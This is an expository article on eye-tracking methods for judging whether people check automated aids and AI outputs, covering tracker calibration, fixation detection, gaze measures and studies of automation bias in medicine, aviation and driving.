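# Eye-tracking measures of how people check automated displays and AI outputs

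## What eye trackers record and what counts as checking an aid

Eye tracking measures where people look, when, and for how long. Psychologists use it to study reading and perception, and engineers use it to design displays. Researchers also use it to study automated aids. An aid is any automated system or AI model that gives a person an alert, a mark, a recommendation or an answer, such as a cockpit collision-warning system or a chatbot that answers medical questions. Aids make mistakes, so their safety depends partly on whether users look at the information behind the output, and an eye tracker can record whether they do.

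A doctor has a chest X-ray on her screen next to an AI model's diagnosis of fluid around the lungs, and she accepts the diagnosis. She may have examined the X-ray and found the fluid herself, or she may have read only the AI's diagnosis. Her answer is the same either way, and so is the patient's treatment as long as the AI is right. Whether she examined the X-ray matters when the AI is wrong, but even then we can't tell from her answer alone, because a doctor can study an X-ray closely and still accept a mistaken diagnosis.

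In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people with clinical training, from medical students to attending physicians, to each judge 24 chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs, with an AI recommendation shown beside each image. The experimenters wrote the recommendations themselves and made six of the 24 wrong, without telling participants how many. Half the participants could also open a card with hints on where in the image to look. For each trial, the software logged whether the participant took a visible checking step, such as zooming into the X-ray or opening the card.

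When the AI's recommendation was wrong, participants without the card followed it in 48.8% of trials. They did so with no logged check in 37.5% of all wrong-AI trials, and after zooming into the image or inspecting part of it in 11.3%. In about a third of the wrong-AI trials, the same group rejected the recommendation with no logged check. Some of them may have guessed, but presumably many had just looked at the X-ray, which isn't logged because it takes no click.

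### How a video-based tracker works

Most eye trackers today are cameras that film the eye. Felßberg and Strazdas (2025), in *RELAY*, describe the usual method. Small lamps shine invisible infrared light onto the eye. The cornea, the clear front surface, reflects some of it as a bright spot called the corneal reflection. Most of the light that enters the pupil stays inside, so the pupil looks like a dark disc in the image. If the lamp is in line with the camera, light reflects back off the retina and the pupil looks bright instead. Software uses brightness to locate the pupil and the corneal reflection in every frame.

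When the eye turns, the pupil moves across the picture while the reflection stays almost still. The two are close together when a person looks straight at the tracker and move apart as the person looks further away from it. If a tracker followed only the pupil, a turn of the eye would look the same as a shift of the head, and the person would need a chin rest. Measuring the pupil's position relative to the reflection corrects for small head movements, but not large ones.

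At this stage the tracker has only measured a distance in the camera's image. To convert that distance into a position on the screen, the operator calibrates the tracker by having the person look at targets in known positions, typically between 1 and 13 of them (Nyström, Hooge and colleagues, 2025, *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3*). Each person needs a separate calibration because no visible feature of the eye marks the exact direction of gaze, and the direction in which the pupil points differs from it by an amount that varies from person to person.

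The conversion can be a simple formula. Let *u* and *v* be the horizontal and vertical distances between the pupil and the reflection. A common choice for the horizontal screen position *x* is

x = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + a₃uv + a₄u² + a₅v²

with a second formula of the same form for the vertical position. During calibration *x* is known, because the person is looking at a known target, and the software solves for the six coefficients. Six unknowns need at least six targets, and extra targets average out some of the error. Afterwards the software runs the formula the other way round in practice, from each new *u* and *v* to an unknown *x*. Other trackers start from a geometric model of the eyeball and need only to fit a few personal values, such as the curvature of the cornea, so they can manage with fewer targets. Han and colleagues used glasses that they calibrated on a single point. A second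 set of targets then usually serves to test how well the calibration worked.

Trackers mounted below a screen record gaze positions on that screen. Tracking glasses let the wearer walk about, but they record gaze positions in the video from a forward-facing camera, and a person or program must then work out which object was at each position. Calibration can also take more work. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which gave doctors AI advice in a simulated intensive-care ward, had each doctor look at five markers on a laptop, then nine on a large television from one metre and again from two.

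The tracker estimates where a person is looking 30 to 2,000 times a second, depending on the model. Nyström and colleagues explain that the slow end of that range is enough to identify which object a person looked at, because even a short look gives about three samples in a row. The raw output is a list of times and positions, each with some error.

### Fixations, saccades and the part of the scene people see sharply

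When a person studies a still picture, an eye tracker records mostly fixations and saccades. In a fixation, the eye stays nearly still on one place. A saccade is the fast jump to the next place. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*, a review of eye-movement research, reports that the average fixation lasts 200 to 300 milliseconds and the typical saccade 20 to 50 milliseconds, with about three saccades a second. People take in very little during a saccade, so they learn almost everything from a display during fixations.

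Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2018), in *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?*, surveyed 124 eye-movement researchers and found that their definitions of the two terms varied widely, with no apparent relation to their background or experience. One source of confusion is whether a fixation means that the eye is still in the head or that the gaze stays on an object. The two are nearly the same when a seated person looks at a still image.

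The eye jumps so often because only a small part of the retina gives sharp vision. This part is the fovea, and it covers roughly the central 2 degrees of the visual field. Degrees here are degrees of visual angle, the angle that an object takes up at the eye. An object of size *s* at distance *d* has a visual angle of

θ = 2 · arctan(s / 2d)

so the same object takes up a smaller angle when it is further away. At 60 centimetres, an ordinary distance from a monitor, 2 degrees come to about 2.1 centimetres of screen. *Perception and Action in Sports* offers a handier measure, the nail of one's own thumb at arm's length.

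Peripheral vision covers everything outside the fovea and grows blurrier with distance from it. It also gives less precise information about position and makes it hard to separate an object from its neighbours, according to *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision*. It remains very sensitive to movement. A person who fixates the AI's text can therefore be aware of the X-ray beside it, and may notice something large and obvious there, but will not make out a faint line at the edge of a lung.

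When a 30 by 30 centimetre X-ray is viewed on a monitor 60 centimetres away, the fovea covers less than half of one percent of the image at a time. Covering all of it would take about 260 fixations, or nearly a minute and a half at three per second. Even careful readers look directly at only some parts of the image, using peripheral vision and experience to choose them. Looking directly at every part is therefore not a realistic standard for a complete check.

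### Verification and the ways it fails

Verification means comparing the aid's output with the raw data before accepting or rejecting it. The raw data are whatever the output can be checked against, such as the X-ray for a doctor reviewing an AI diagnosis, an instrument reading for a pilot, or the cited source for someone reading an AI-written answer. Looking at the raw data without comparing them with the output doesn't count as verification. An eye tracker could easily miss some checks that do count. For example, a doctor who studied the X-ray before the AI's diagnosis appeared can compare the diagnosis with what she remembers, without looking at the image again.

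Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and to disregard information that contradicts it. One of the two kinds of error it can lead to is the commission error, in which a person follows an aid's output when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues produced many of these errors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures don't estimate error rates in practice, because the suggestions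 were staged and were wrong more often than a hospital would presumably tolerate. The ratings also don't show how closely the radiologists looked at the images.

An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the aid did not report it. Suppose a program marks suspicious spots on mammograms but leaves a small tumour unmarked. A radiologist who would have found the tumour without the program misses it, because they take the absence of a mark to mean that nothing is wrong there. Omission errors are harder to study through gaze because there is no output on the screen for the person to look back at, so the researcher has to know where the person should have looked unprompted.

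Complacency means checking an aid less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A person can therefore be complacent for years without making an error, if the aid happens to be right every time. Nor does an error prove complacency, because the participants in the X-ray experiment who zoomed in and still adopted wrong advice had made some effort to check. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the earlier experiments, reports that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. On that account, complacency depends at least partly on where people direct their attention, so eye tracking is an obvious way to look for it.

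### The first measurements in cockpits

The practice of drawing conclusions about work from fixation counts goes back to the US Air Force in the late 1940s. In *Eye Fixations of Aircraft Pilots*, Fitts, Jones and Milton (1949) wanted to find the best way to arrange the instruments on a panel. They used a mirror on the panel to film the eyes of 40 pilots while a ground controller guided each one towards the runway. A hood blocked the pilots' view outside. Each pilot flew two approaches, and the camera ran for 30 seconds at two points in each, which gave about 80 minutes of film. Assistants compared each frame with photographs of the same pilot looking at each instrument in turn, which amounts to calibrating by hand.

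In the film that Fitts and colleagues studied, the pilots made 93 fixations a minute on average, and 77% of them fell on three instruments: the directional gyro, which shows the heading; the gyro horizon, which shows whether the aircraft is level; and the airspeed indicator.

- **Importance.** They ranked the instruments by the share of time the pilots spent on each. The directional gyro came first with 49%. A ranking by number of fixations would have put the same three instruments on top but changed the order below them. The engine panel got the fewest looks of all, yet it came fifth of seven by time because each look lasted 0.88 seconds.
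- **Difficulty.** They took the length of a fixation as a sign of how hard an instrument was to read. Looks at the directional gyro grew longer as the runway came closer, while their number hardly changed. The explanation they preferred was that pilots try to hold the heading more exactly near the ground and so must read the dial more exactly.
- **Links.** They counted how often the eyes moved from each instrument to each other one. Of 42 possible moves, just four made up 59% of the total, all of them between the directional gyro and one of the other two main instruments. Instruments with strong links, they argued, belong close together.

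In this work, a "fixation" meant a whole visit to an instrument, including the time the eyes took to get there, so the average of 0.67 seconds is much longer than the modern figure. The series continued for years, and by the seventh report, *Fixations During Day and Night GCA Approaches*, Milton, McIntosh and Cole (1952) were recording pilots in front of an experimental panel.

Fitts and colleagues cautioned that the strong links might partly reflect the layout of the pilots' panel. They also noted that a safety pilot was on board, which may have eased the fear of flying into the ground and so led to fewer looks at the altimeter. This is close to the later idea of complacency, that people may look less at an instrument when they believe someone else is watching out for them. But the film could not show whether the pilots looked at the altimeter too little or as much as they needed to with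 a second pilot beside them.

Later research on aids faces the same difficulty, and there are three main views of what gaze can show. The most direct is that people are checking when they look at the raw data and move their eyes between it and the aid's output. Another view is that counts of these looks and eye movements show whether checking is good or bad only when compared with how much checking the situation calls for, since a few glances may be plenty for a reliable aid but far too few for a poor one. The most sceptical view is that looking at something does not establish that a person has processed it, because the eyes can rest on a tumour that the person never notices. Han and colleagues, who relied mainly on gaze measures, partly accept this last view, noting that frequent eye movements between the AI's output and the X-ray may also come from uncertainty or a difficult image.

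## How gaze is turned into measures of verification

Before a researcher can report that a doctor compared an AI's diagnosis with the X-ray four times, software has to group the tracker's raw gaze positions into fixations, and someone has to assign each fixation to a part of the screen. Different choices at either step can give different results from the same recording.

### Finding the fixations

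*Identifying Fixations and Saccades in Eye-Tracking Protocols* (Salvucci and Goldberg, 2000) describes two simple methods that are still widely used. One relies on the eye's speed, which is usually below 100 degrees of visual angle per second during a fixation and above 300 during a saccade. The software calculates the speed between consecutive samples, labels slow samples as fixation and fast ones as saccade, and joins each unbroken run of slow samples into one fixation. It then records each fixation's average position, start time and duration.

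Researchers usually set the speed threshold well below 100 degrees per second. Salvucci and Goldberg cite a study that used 20, and the eye-tracker maker Tobii uses 30 in its standard filter. A low threshold catches small saccades but is sensitive to noise. At 500 samples a second, neighbouring samples are 2 milliseconds apart, so an error of 0.1 degrees between two of them looks like a movement of 50 degrees per second. With a threshold of 45, that error would split one fixation into two. If the threshold is too high, the software misses short saccades and merges separate fixations, as Trabulsi, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Optimizing Fixation Filters for Eye-Tracking on Small Screens*.

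The other method relies on spread, or dispersion. The software takes a group of consecutive samples just long enough to be a fixation, typically 100 to 200 milliseconds, and computes

D = [max(x) − min(x)] + [max(y) − min(y)]

where *x* and *y* are the horizontal and vertical gaze positions. If D is above the threshold, the software drops the first sample and tries again from the next one. If D is below it, the software keeps adding samples until D goes over, and records the samples up to that point as one fixation. Salvucci and Goldberg gave 0.5 to 1 degree as a suitable threshold, and *Detecting gaze shifts of moving observers in dynamic environments* still gave the same range in 2026.

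The number of fixations depends heavily on this threshold. Llanes-Jurado, Marín-Morales and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Calibration of an Eye-Tracking Fixation Identification Algorithm*, tried thresholds from 0 to 2.5 degrees on recordings of 57 people in a virtual-reality headset. In their description, the count is zero at the strictest threshold, because even a resting eye jitters by more than that threshold allows. As the threshold loosens, the count rises to a peak, then falls as neighbouring fixations merge, until the whole recording becomes one fixation at a very loose threshold.

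Changing the threshold can even reverse a finding. *Parsing eye-tracking data of variable quality to provide accurate fixation duration estimates* describes an experiment by Shic and colleagues in which the average fixation was longer on faces than on blocks of colour when the dispersion threshold was under 3 degrees, but shorter when it was over 3 degrees. A 3-degree threshold is only slightly looser than what is usually advised for adults.

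Nir and Deouell (2026), in *Systematic classification differences across eye movement detection algorithms*, ran seven algorithms on 20 recordings of people looking at pictures and compared the output with fixations two experts had marked by hand. The basic speed method found 92% of the fixation starts one expert had marked, close to the other expert's 96%, while the dispersion method found only 39%. On recordings from a different tracker, however, the dispersion method did better than the speed method, so neither is safer in general.

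Some of this disagreement comes from very small saccades and very short fixations, which researchers can remove afterwards. Hooge, Niehorster and colleagues (2022), in *Fixation classification*, also compared seven algorithms, scoring agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The average score was 0.47. It rose to 0.93 after they removed every saccade smaller than 1 degree, which joins the fixations on either side, and then every fixation shorter than 60 milliseconds. The cleanup didn't work on their noisiest recordings, which only one of the algorithms could handle.

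The same paper lists cut-offs chosen by earlier researchers, ranging from 0.7 to 3 degrees for the smallest saccade and from 40 to 230 milliseconds for the shortest fixation. Saccade cut-offs near 3 degrees are a problem for research on aids, because saccades are typically about 2 degrees long in reading and about 4 degrees across a picture. A 3-degree cut-off would therefore merge many of the fixations on an AI's written advice but leave most of those on the X-ray separate, which would overstate how often the doctor looked at the X-ray relative to the advice. The time recorded on each would hardly change, since merged fixations keep their duration.

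Noise can also differ between groups. *Introducing the kollaR package* points out that if one group's recordings have more gaps, its fixations break up more often, so the group will seem to make more fixations in the same total looking time. Readers can judge this risk only if researchers report their settings, and many don't. The 2026 review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* covered 23 studies. Nine clearly named their detection algorithm, and seven gave all the thresholds.

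### Drawing the areas of interest

An area of interest is a region the researcher draws on the screen, such as one box around the AI's text and another around the X-ray. Software assigns each fixation to the area that contains it. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6* (Hooge, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) repeats the advice that an area should be at least 1 to 1.5 degrees across, because even accurate trackers are typically off by about half a degree. At 60 centimetres from the screen, 1.5 degrees is about 1.6 centimetres, or roughly three lines of ordinary text. Researchers can therefore usually tell whether someone was reading the AI's explanation, but not which line of it.

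How far an area should extend beyond the object depends on how well people can recognise that object without looking straight at it. Similar shapes close by make recognition harder, an effect called crowding. A pilot can read a large dial on an empty panel while looking a little to one side, so a wide margin makes sense. A small nodule among ribs and blood vessels needs a more direct look. Hooge and colleagues suggest testing this with a pen. The researcher holds the pen over the object, then moves it slowly away while an observer follows it with their eyes, and stops when the observer can no longer identify the object. Repeating this in several directions shows roughly how large the area should be.

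The researcher also has to decide which parts of the display count as raw data. If the whole X-ray is one area, a fixation on the patient's shoulder counts as looking at the raw data even when the question is whether there is fluid at the bottom of the lungs. A smaller area around the lung bases would be a better test of verification, but it would miss checks by a doctor who had a good reason to look elsewhere. Some aids draw their marks directly on the image, so no boundary can separate looks at the advice from looks at the raw data.

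There is rarely one correct set of areas of interest, so Hooge and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with slightly different ones. A result that disappears when an area is enlarged by a few millimetres is weak evidence.

### Counts, times and shares

The **fixation count** is the number of fixations in an area. A count of zero is the most informative. If a doctor makes no fixations on the X-ray after the AI's diagnosis appears, she can't have gone back to inspect its fine detail. A high count is harder to interpret because larger areas and longer trials collect more fixations.

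Krejtz, Duchowski and colleagues (2016), in *Gaze Transitions when Learning with Multimedia*, give an example of how fixation counts can mislead. They recorded 43 school students learning to solve a puzzle from a page of text with a still picture, an animation or an interactive simulation beside it. Students who stayed on the page longer made more fixations. After allowing for that, students with the simulation averaged 24 fixations, against 39 for those with the still picture. Their fixations were also longer, 317 milliseconds against 226, which the researchers took as a sign of greater effort. The lower count therefore may not mean that they paid less attention.

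**Dwell share** is the time spent on one area divided by the time spent on all of them. For the raw data,

dwell share = time on raw data / time on all areas

Dividing the time spent looking at an area by the total time makes short and long trials easier to compare, though looking at an area for half of a two-second trial is a much weaker check than looking at it for half of a one-minute trial. Some researchers add up only the durations of fixations in an area, while others count every gaze sample that falls there. Trabulsi and colleagues report that the second method gives times about 20% longer. If the percentage increase is the same for all areas, each area's share stays about the same.

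A bigger difficulty is that dwell share depends on the amount of text. Suppose a doctor reads four words a second and spends 10 seconds on the X-ray. With 20 words of AI advice, she reads for 5 seconds and the X-ray's dwell share is 67%. If the AI adds an explanation that brings the text to 100 words, she reads for 25 seconds and the share drops to 29%, although she examined the X-ray for just as long. Studies that compare short advice with long explanations should report the time in seconds alongside the share.

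**Time to first fixation** is how long a person takes to first look at the raw data, normally counted from the moment the advice appears. A short time might mean that the person checks the data out of habit. It could equally mean that the data are in the middle of the screen, where people tend to look. *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference*, a 2026 study of how chatbots display their sources, treats the measure as a sign of how easily people find something, which indicates little about how thoroughly they check it. If a person never looks at the raw data in a trial, that trial has no time to first fixation. Averages that omit these trials leave out the cases where people didn't check, so researchers should report the number of omitted trials.

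The **share of required items fixated** is the number of items a person looked at divided by the number that a proper check requires. If confirming an alarm requires four instrument readings and the pilot looks at three, the share is 75%. This measure is closer to verification than total time is, because a long look at one instrument doesn't make up for missing another. It is also the most useful of these measures for omission errors. However, someone has to decide which items are required, and the share will be too low for a pilot who can judge one of them without looking directly at it.

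This share also depends on the settings for detecting fixations, because a single short fixation decides whether an item counts. Trabulsi and colleagues had the same problem when measuring the proportion of people who had seen a brand in a phone's social media feed. Adjusting the settings for a small, scrolling screen made that proportion 19% more accurate than with the manufacturer's defaults.

A visit is an unbroken run of fixations in one area, and a **revisit** is any visit after the first. A doctor who returns to the X-ray several times may be checking one claim after another, but she may also have forgotten what she saw or found the image hard to read. Longer trials allow more revisits, and so do longer explanations if the reader reads them in stages.

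Fixation counts and dwell shares don't show the order in which people look at things. Suppose two people each make six fixations of 250 milliseconds on either the advice (A) or the raw data (R). One looks in the order A R A R A R and the other in the order A A A R R R. If we ignore the brief saccades between fixations, their measures are as follows:

| Measure | A R A R A R | A A A R R R |
|---|---|---|
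| Fixations on raw data | 3 | 3 |
| Dwell share of raw data | 50% | 50% |
| Time to first fixation on raw data | 250 ms | 750 ms |
| Revisits to raw data | 2 | 0 |
| Gaze transitions between A and R | 5 | 1 |

The first person might be comparing the advice with the data point by point. The second seems to have read all the advice before turning to the data. Either could be a good check, particularly if the advice is short enough to remember.

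### Gaze transitions and cross-checking

A gaze transition is a move from one area to another. Researchers record transitions in a matrix with a row for each area the eyes leave and a column for each area they move to. Krejtz and colleagues made a matrix with ten areas: eight lines of text, the picture and the empty space around them. They divided each cell by its row total, so each row gives the probability that the eyes go to each area next. The diagonal cells hold self-transitions, in which one fixation follows another in the same area.

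The person who looked A A A R R R has this matrix.

| From | To A | To R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| R | 0 | 1 |

For the sequence A R A R A R, the diagonal cells are 0 and the other two are 1, because this person never looks at the same area twice in a row.

A simple cross-checking index gives the share of moves between areas that link the advice and the raw data:

C = (transitions from A to R + transitions from R to A) / all transitions between different areas

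The index is useful only if the screen has at least one area besides A and R. With only those two, every transition is between A and R, so C is 1 for both people in the example, even though one made five transitions and the other made one. Reports of C should therefore always include the number of transitions, or the number per minute if trials differ in length.

Now add a third area, the patient's notes. Suppose a doctor makes 20 moves between areas, 12 of them between the AI's diagnosis and the X-ray, so that C is 0.60. This sounds like a lot of cross-checking, but if most of her fixations are on the X-ray, many of her moves will begin or end there whatever she is doing. The researcher can estimate how many to expect by chance. Let p(A), p(R) and p(N) be the shares of her fixations on the diagnosis, the X-ray and the notes. If each fixation fell at random according to these shares, the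 expected value of the index would be

E = 2 · p(A) · p(R) / [1 − p(A)² − p(R)² − p(N)²]

The top of the fraction is the probability that two successive fixations are on the diagnosis and the X-ray, in either order. The bottom is the probability that they are on two different areas. With shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, E is 0.24 / 0.56, or about 0.43. A corrected index is then

C′ = (C − E) / (1 − E)

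which comes to 0.30. It is 0 when the doctor switches between the diagnosis and the X-ray no more than chance would predict, 1 when all her moves are between those two, and negative when she avoids going from one to the other.

When there are only two areas, E is also 1 and the correction can't be computed. The researcher can instead correct the number of transitions by comparing it with the average for the same fixations in random order. For *n* fixations, that average is 2 · n(A) · n(R) / n, which is 3 in the six-fixation example. One person made five transitions and the other made one. Of the 20 possible orders, two have five transitions and two have one, so each result would occur by chance one time in ten, and six fixations are too few to show that either person wasn't looking around at random.

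In longer recordings, random order is an unrealistic comparison, because reading takes several fixations in a row. Most people will therefore switch between areas much less often than in the shuffled data, even if they check carefully. C′ is less affected by this, since it uses only the moves between different areas. Neither correction accounts for layout, the problem that Fitts and colleagues had with their instrument panel. People move their eyes more easily between neighbouring areas, so placing the AI's text right next to the X-ray could raise the index without making anyone check more carefully.

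The index also does not count indirect comparisons. A doctor who reads the diagnosis, looks something up in the notes and then turns to the X-ray makes no direct move from A to R, even though she may be checking carefully.

### Transition entropy

Transition entropy reduces a whole matrix to one number, and Krejtz and colleagues used it to compare groups of students. Its usual formula is

H = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

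Here p(j|i) is the probability that the next fixation is on area *j* when the current one is on area *i*, and p(i) is the weight given to area *i*. H is the average uncertainty, in bits, about where the eyes will go next. It is 0 if the current area always determines the next one, and highest if every area is equally likely to come next. The maximum is 1 bit for two areas and 2 bits for four.

For A R A R A R, the current area always predicts the next one, so H is 0. For A A A R R R, a fixation on R is always followed by another on R, which adds nothing. From A, the eyes stay in two cases out of three and move to R in the third, so the uncertainty is

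−(2/3 · log₂ 2/3 + 1/3 · log₂ 1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

Three of the five transitions start from A, so p(A) is 0.6 and H is about 0.55 bits. The person who made five transitions therefore has lower entropy than the person who made one. Someone who alternates regularly between the advice and the data is highly predictable, so high entropy does not mean more cross-checking.

Researchers also compute H in different ways. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, define p(i) as the observed probability of viewing an area. In the example, p(A) is then 0.5, which lowers the second person's entropy to 0.46 bits. *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance*, a study of error detection in a cockpit, leaves out self-transitions and weights each area by the number of visits to it. *Action capability constrains visuo‐motor complexity during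 planning and performance in on‐sight climbing* also leaves them out but weights areas by viewing time. Without self-transitions, both people in the example have an entropy of 0, because gaze leaving either area can only go to the other. Values from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies computed H the same way.

Entropy needs a lot of data as well. Ten areas give a matrix of 100 cells, but a 20-second trial at three fixations a second yields only about 59 transitions, so many cells stay empty. *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving* notes that empty cells make estimates unstable. *Social wayfinding in virtual reality* divided the scene into 216 regions, and the researchers couldn't compute meaningful values for some participants in phases when their gaze barely moved.

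Whether lower entropy is a good sign depends on the task. Krejtz and colleagues found lower entropy among the students with the interactive simulation than among those with the still picture (0.38 against 0.49), and took this as a sign of more careful study. Cui and colleagues reanalysed recordings of students who did three tasks at once, including keeping a moving target inside a square with a joystick and watching four gauges with the help of a warning light that was right only 70% of the time. When the joystick task became harder, entropy fell from 0.23 to 0.19. They concluded that the students had narrowed their scanning to cope with the load, which does not suggest better checking.

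Cui and colleagues treated each task as one area, so the warning light and the gauges were in the same area. A student who saw the light turn red and then looked down at the gauges to confirm the fault made no transition between areas. This suited their question about how people divide attention between tasks, but studying verification would have required separate areas for the light and the gauges.

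### When the looking happens

The purpose of a fixation on the raw data can depend on when it occurs. A doctor who examines the X-ray before the AI's diagnosis appears is making an independent assessment. If she then checks the diagnosis from memory, a count of gaze transitions between the two will show almost no cross-checking, but it would be wrong to call her complacent.

A doctor who looks at the X-ray only after reading the AI's diagnosis may be verifying it, or may be looking for signs that it is right. Suppose the AI reports fluid around the left lung. A careful doctor and a trusting one would probably both start with the base of that lung, but the careful one is more likely to go on to things that could count against the diagnosis, such as the other lung for comparison, or signs of a collapsed lung, which can look similar. Measuring gaze separately on areas with evidence for and against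 the diagnosis would help to tell the two apart, though it can't establish what the doctor was thinking.

Researchers should therefore divide each trial at the moment the advice appears and compute the measures separately for each part. If the advice is on the screen from the start, they can divide the trial at the first fixation on the advice. This is less exact because the person may already have seen a large coloured label in peripheral vision. An ordinary transition matrix doesn't replace this step because it adds up gaze shifts from the whole recording and doesn't show when each one happened.

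### Pupil size

Most eye trackers also measure the pupil, which widens when people work on something difficult. In principle, this could help distinguish a doctor who is studying the X-ray from one whose eyes are merely resting on it. But pupils respond much more strongly to light. Mental effort typically widens them by a few tenths of a millimetre, while going from bright light to darkness widens them by several millimetres.

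An X-ray is mostly dark and a panel of text is often white, so people's pupils will tend to be larger while they look at the X-ray, however hard they are thinking. Changes in pupil size can also take a second or so to develop, and by then the person has usually made two or three more fixations. Researchers can reduce the effect of brightness by matching the brightness of the two areas, or by comparing pupil size on the same image when the AI's advice is right and when it is wrong. Even then, a wider pupil shows only that the person was working harder, and the effort may have gone into understanding the AI's explanation rather than checking its advice.

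## The case that gaze shows whether people check

The most direct interpretation of gaze data is that people check an aid when they look at the raw data, and don't when they look only at the aid's output. The best support for this view is that peripheral vision is too blurry for fine detail, so someone who accepts an AI's answer without looking directly at the detail that could show it to be wrong probably hasn't verified it.

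Other evidence of checking has bigger gaps than gaze data. People may not remember whether they checked, and asking them may make them check more carefully next time. Logs of mouse clicks, such as the one Han and colleagues kept, miss any check that needs no click. An eye tracker runs continuously without anyone having to question participants, though it needs some cooperation from them. Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, told participants to stay still in a chair without wheels, but had to drop five of the 42 because their eyes had moved out of the tracker's range.

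Gaze can also differ when people's answers don't. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can’t Always Tell*, had 54 people each judge 12 factual claims as true or false, with supporting evidence on the screen. Four claims came with no AI advice, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice. The researchers wrote both correct and incorrect advice for every claim, matched in length and format. Participants were right 78% of the time without advice, 77% with correct advice and 82% with incorrect advice, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

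The answers alone showed no apparent effect of the AI. But participants made fewer fixations on the claim and its evidence when they had correct advice than when they had incorrect advice or none. The claim and the evidence formed a single area of interest, so some of the extra fixations may have gone to rereading the claim.

### Why a missing fixation tells more than a fixation

The argument from eyesight is much stronger in one direction than in the other. Suppose people verify the AI's advice in half of all trials. When they do, they fixate the relevant detail 98% of the time, because they can hardly check it otherwise. When they don't, they still fixate it 60% of the time, perhaps because it is near the middle of the screen or because they are looking for something else. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a check in a trial with no fixation:

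P(check | no fixation) = (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.05

For a trial with a fixation, the same calculation gives 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.30), or about 62%. A missing fixation therefore lowers the probability of a check from 50% to 5%, while a fixation raises it only to 62%. Longer looks and repeated moves between the advice and the data would raise the probability further if they are rarer among people who aren't checking. Even these can't prove that someone checked, since people sometimes fail to notice things they look at directly.

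The strong inference from gaze to checking depends on people having fixated the detail in 98% of the trials in which they verified the advice. If they could often check the detail from the corner of an eye or from memory, that figure might be only 70%.

| | Check needs a direct look | Check often possible without one |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation when people check | 98% | 70% |
| Fixation when people don't check | 60% | 60% |
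| Probability of a check after no fixation | 5% | 43% |
| Probability of a check after a fixation | 62% | 54% |

In the right-hand column, gaze provides very little evidence either way. A researcher who wants to rely on missing fixations should therefore choose details too fine for peripheral vision and count looks both before and after the advice appears.

Gaps in the recording are another risk, because a missed fixation looks the same in the data as one that never happened. Sun and colleagues discarded trials in which less than 80% of the gaze data were valid, which is a reasonable rule for comparing averages. But a 20-second trial can meet that threshold with four seconds missing, enough time for about 12 fixations. A researcher needs to check when the gaps occurred before concluding that a particular person never looked at the evidence.

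### Air traffic controllers and drivers

Air traffic control shows why researchers wanted to measure where people look. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would share decisions with controllers. An automated aid warned of conflicts, or pairs of aircraft that would come too close. When the aid was reliable, it improved controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In a second experiment, the aid was imperfect, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

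Gaze can help show whether a controller who missed a conflict never looked at the two aircraft, or looked at both without realising that their paths would meet. A designer might respond to the first problem by drawing attention to neglected traffic and to the second by making the flight paths easier to compare. On simplified displays with only one converging pair, long looks at the two aircraft and frequent shifts of gaze between them and the point of conflict came before successful detections, while more scattered looking came before failures. When many aircraft are on the screen, gaze varies much more, and a controller may look at an aircraft for reasons unrelated to any one conflict.

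In driving studies, researchers have used gaze mainly to estimate trust. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, a 2016 simulator study, 35 people rode in a highly automated car while doing a separate, visually demanding task. Participants who reported more trust in the automation monitored it less often, and a rise in trust over the session went with a fall in monitoring. The researchers concluded that gaze was a more direct measure of trust than other behaviour.

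The change over the session is the more persuasive result, because lasting differences between people, such as a general interest in cars, can't explain it. Tiredness or growing absorption in the other task still could.

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by setting the aid's reliability themselves. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded the scanning of separate groups who flew simulated drones with no aid, a perfect aid, or an aid that was 60% reliable. In a later simulation, the onboard automation was either 95% or 50% reliable, and people looked at the less reliable automation more often and spent more time looking at it. Telling them about the reliability beforehand could also change their trust and how they searched the display.

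We would expect this if people look more because they are checking more. However, an aid that is wrong half the time also produces more events to deal with, and people may have done some of the extra looking while sorting out its mistakes.

### Predicting reliance on AI advice

Cao and Huang were among the first to ask whether gaze shows how much people rely on an AI. They showed participants a picture of a structure built from 15 coloured cubes and asked them to fill in a four-by-four grid to show how it looked from above or below. The view from below was much harder. In practice rounds without the AI, people got 49% of its squares right, compared with 99% for the view from above.

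In the main task, an AI's suggested grid appeared once the participant had filled in four squares. The AI was always right for one group, made a small mistake in four of the ten trials for another, and made large mistakes in every trial for a third. The analysis covered 347 trials from 35 people.

The main gaze measure was the dwell share of the AI's suggestion, compared with the picture and the participant's own grid. Cao and Huang describe its correlation with reliance as strong, but the numbers are modest:

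| What they compared with dwell share on the AI's suggestion | View from below | View from above |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the final answer and the suggestion | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Participant's own rating of reliance | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Participant's own rating of trust | 0.04 | 0.07 |

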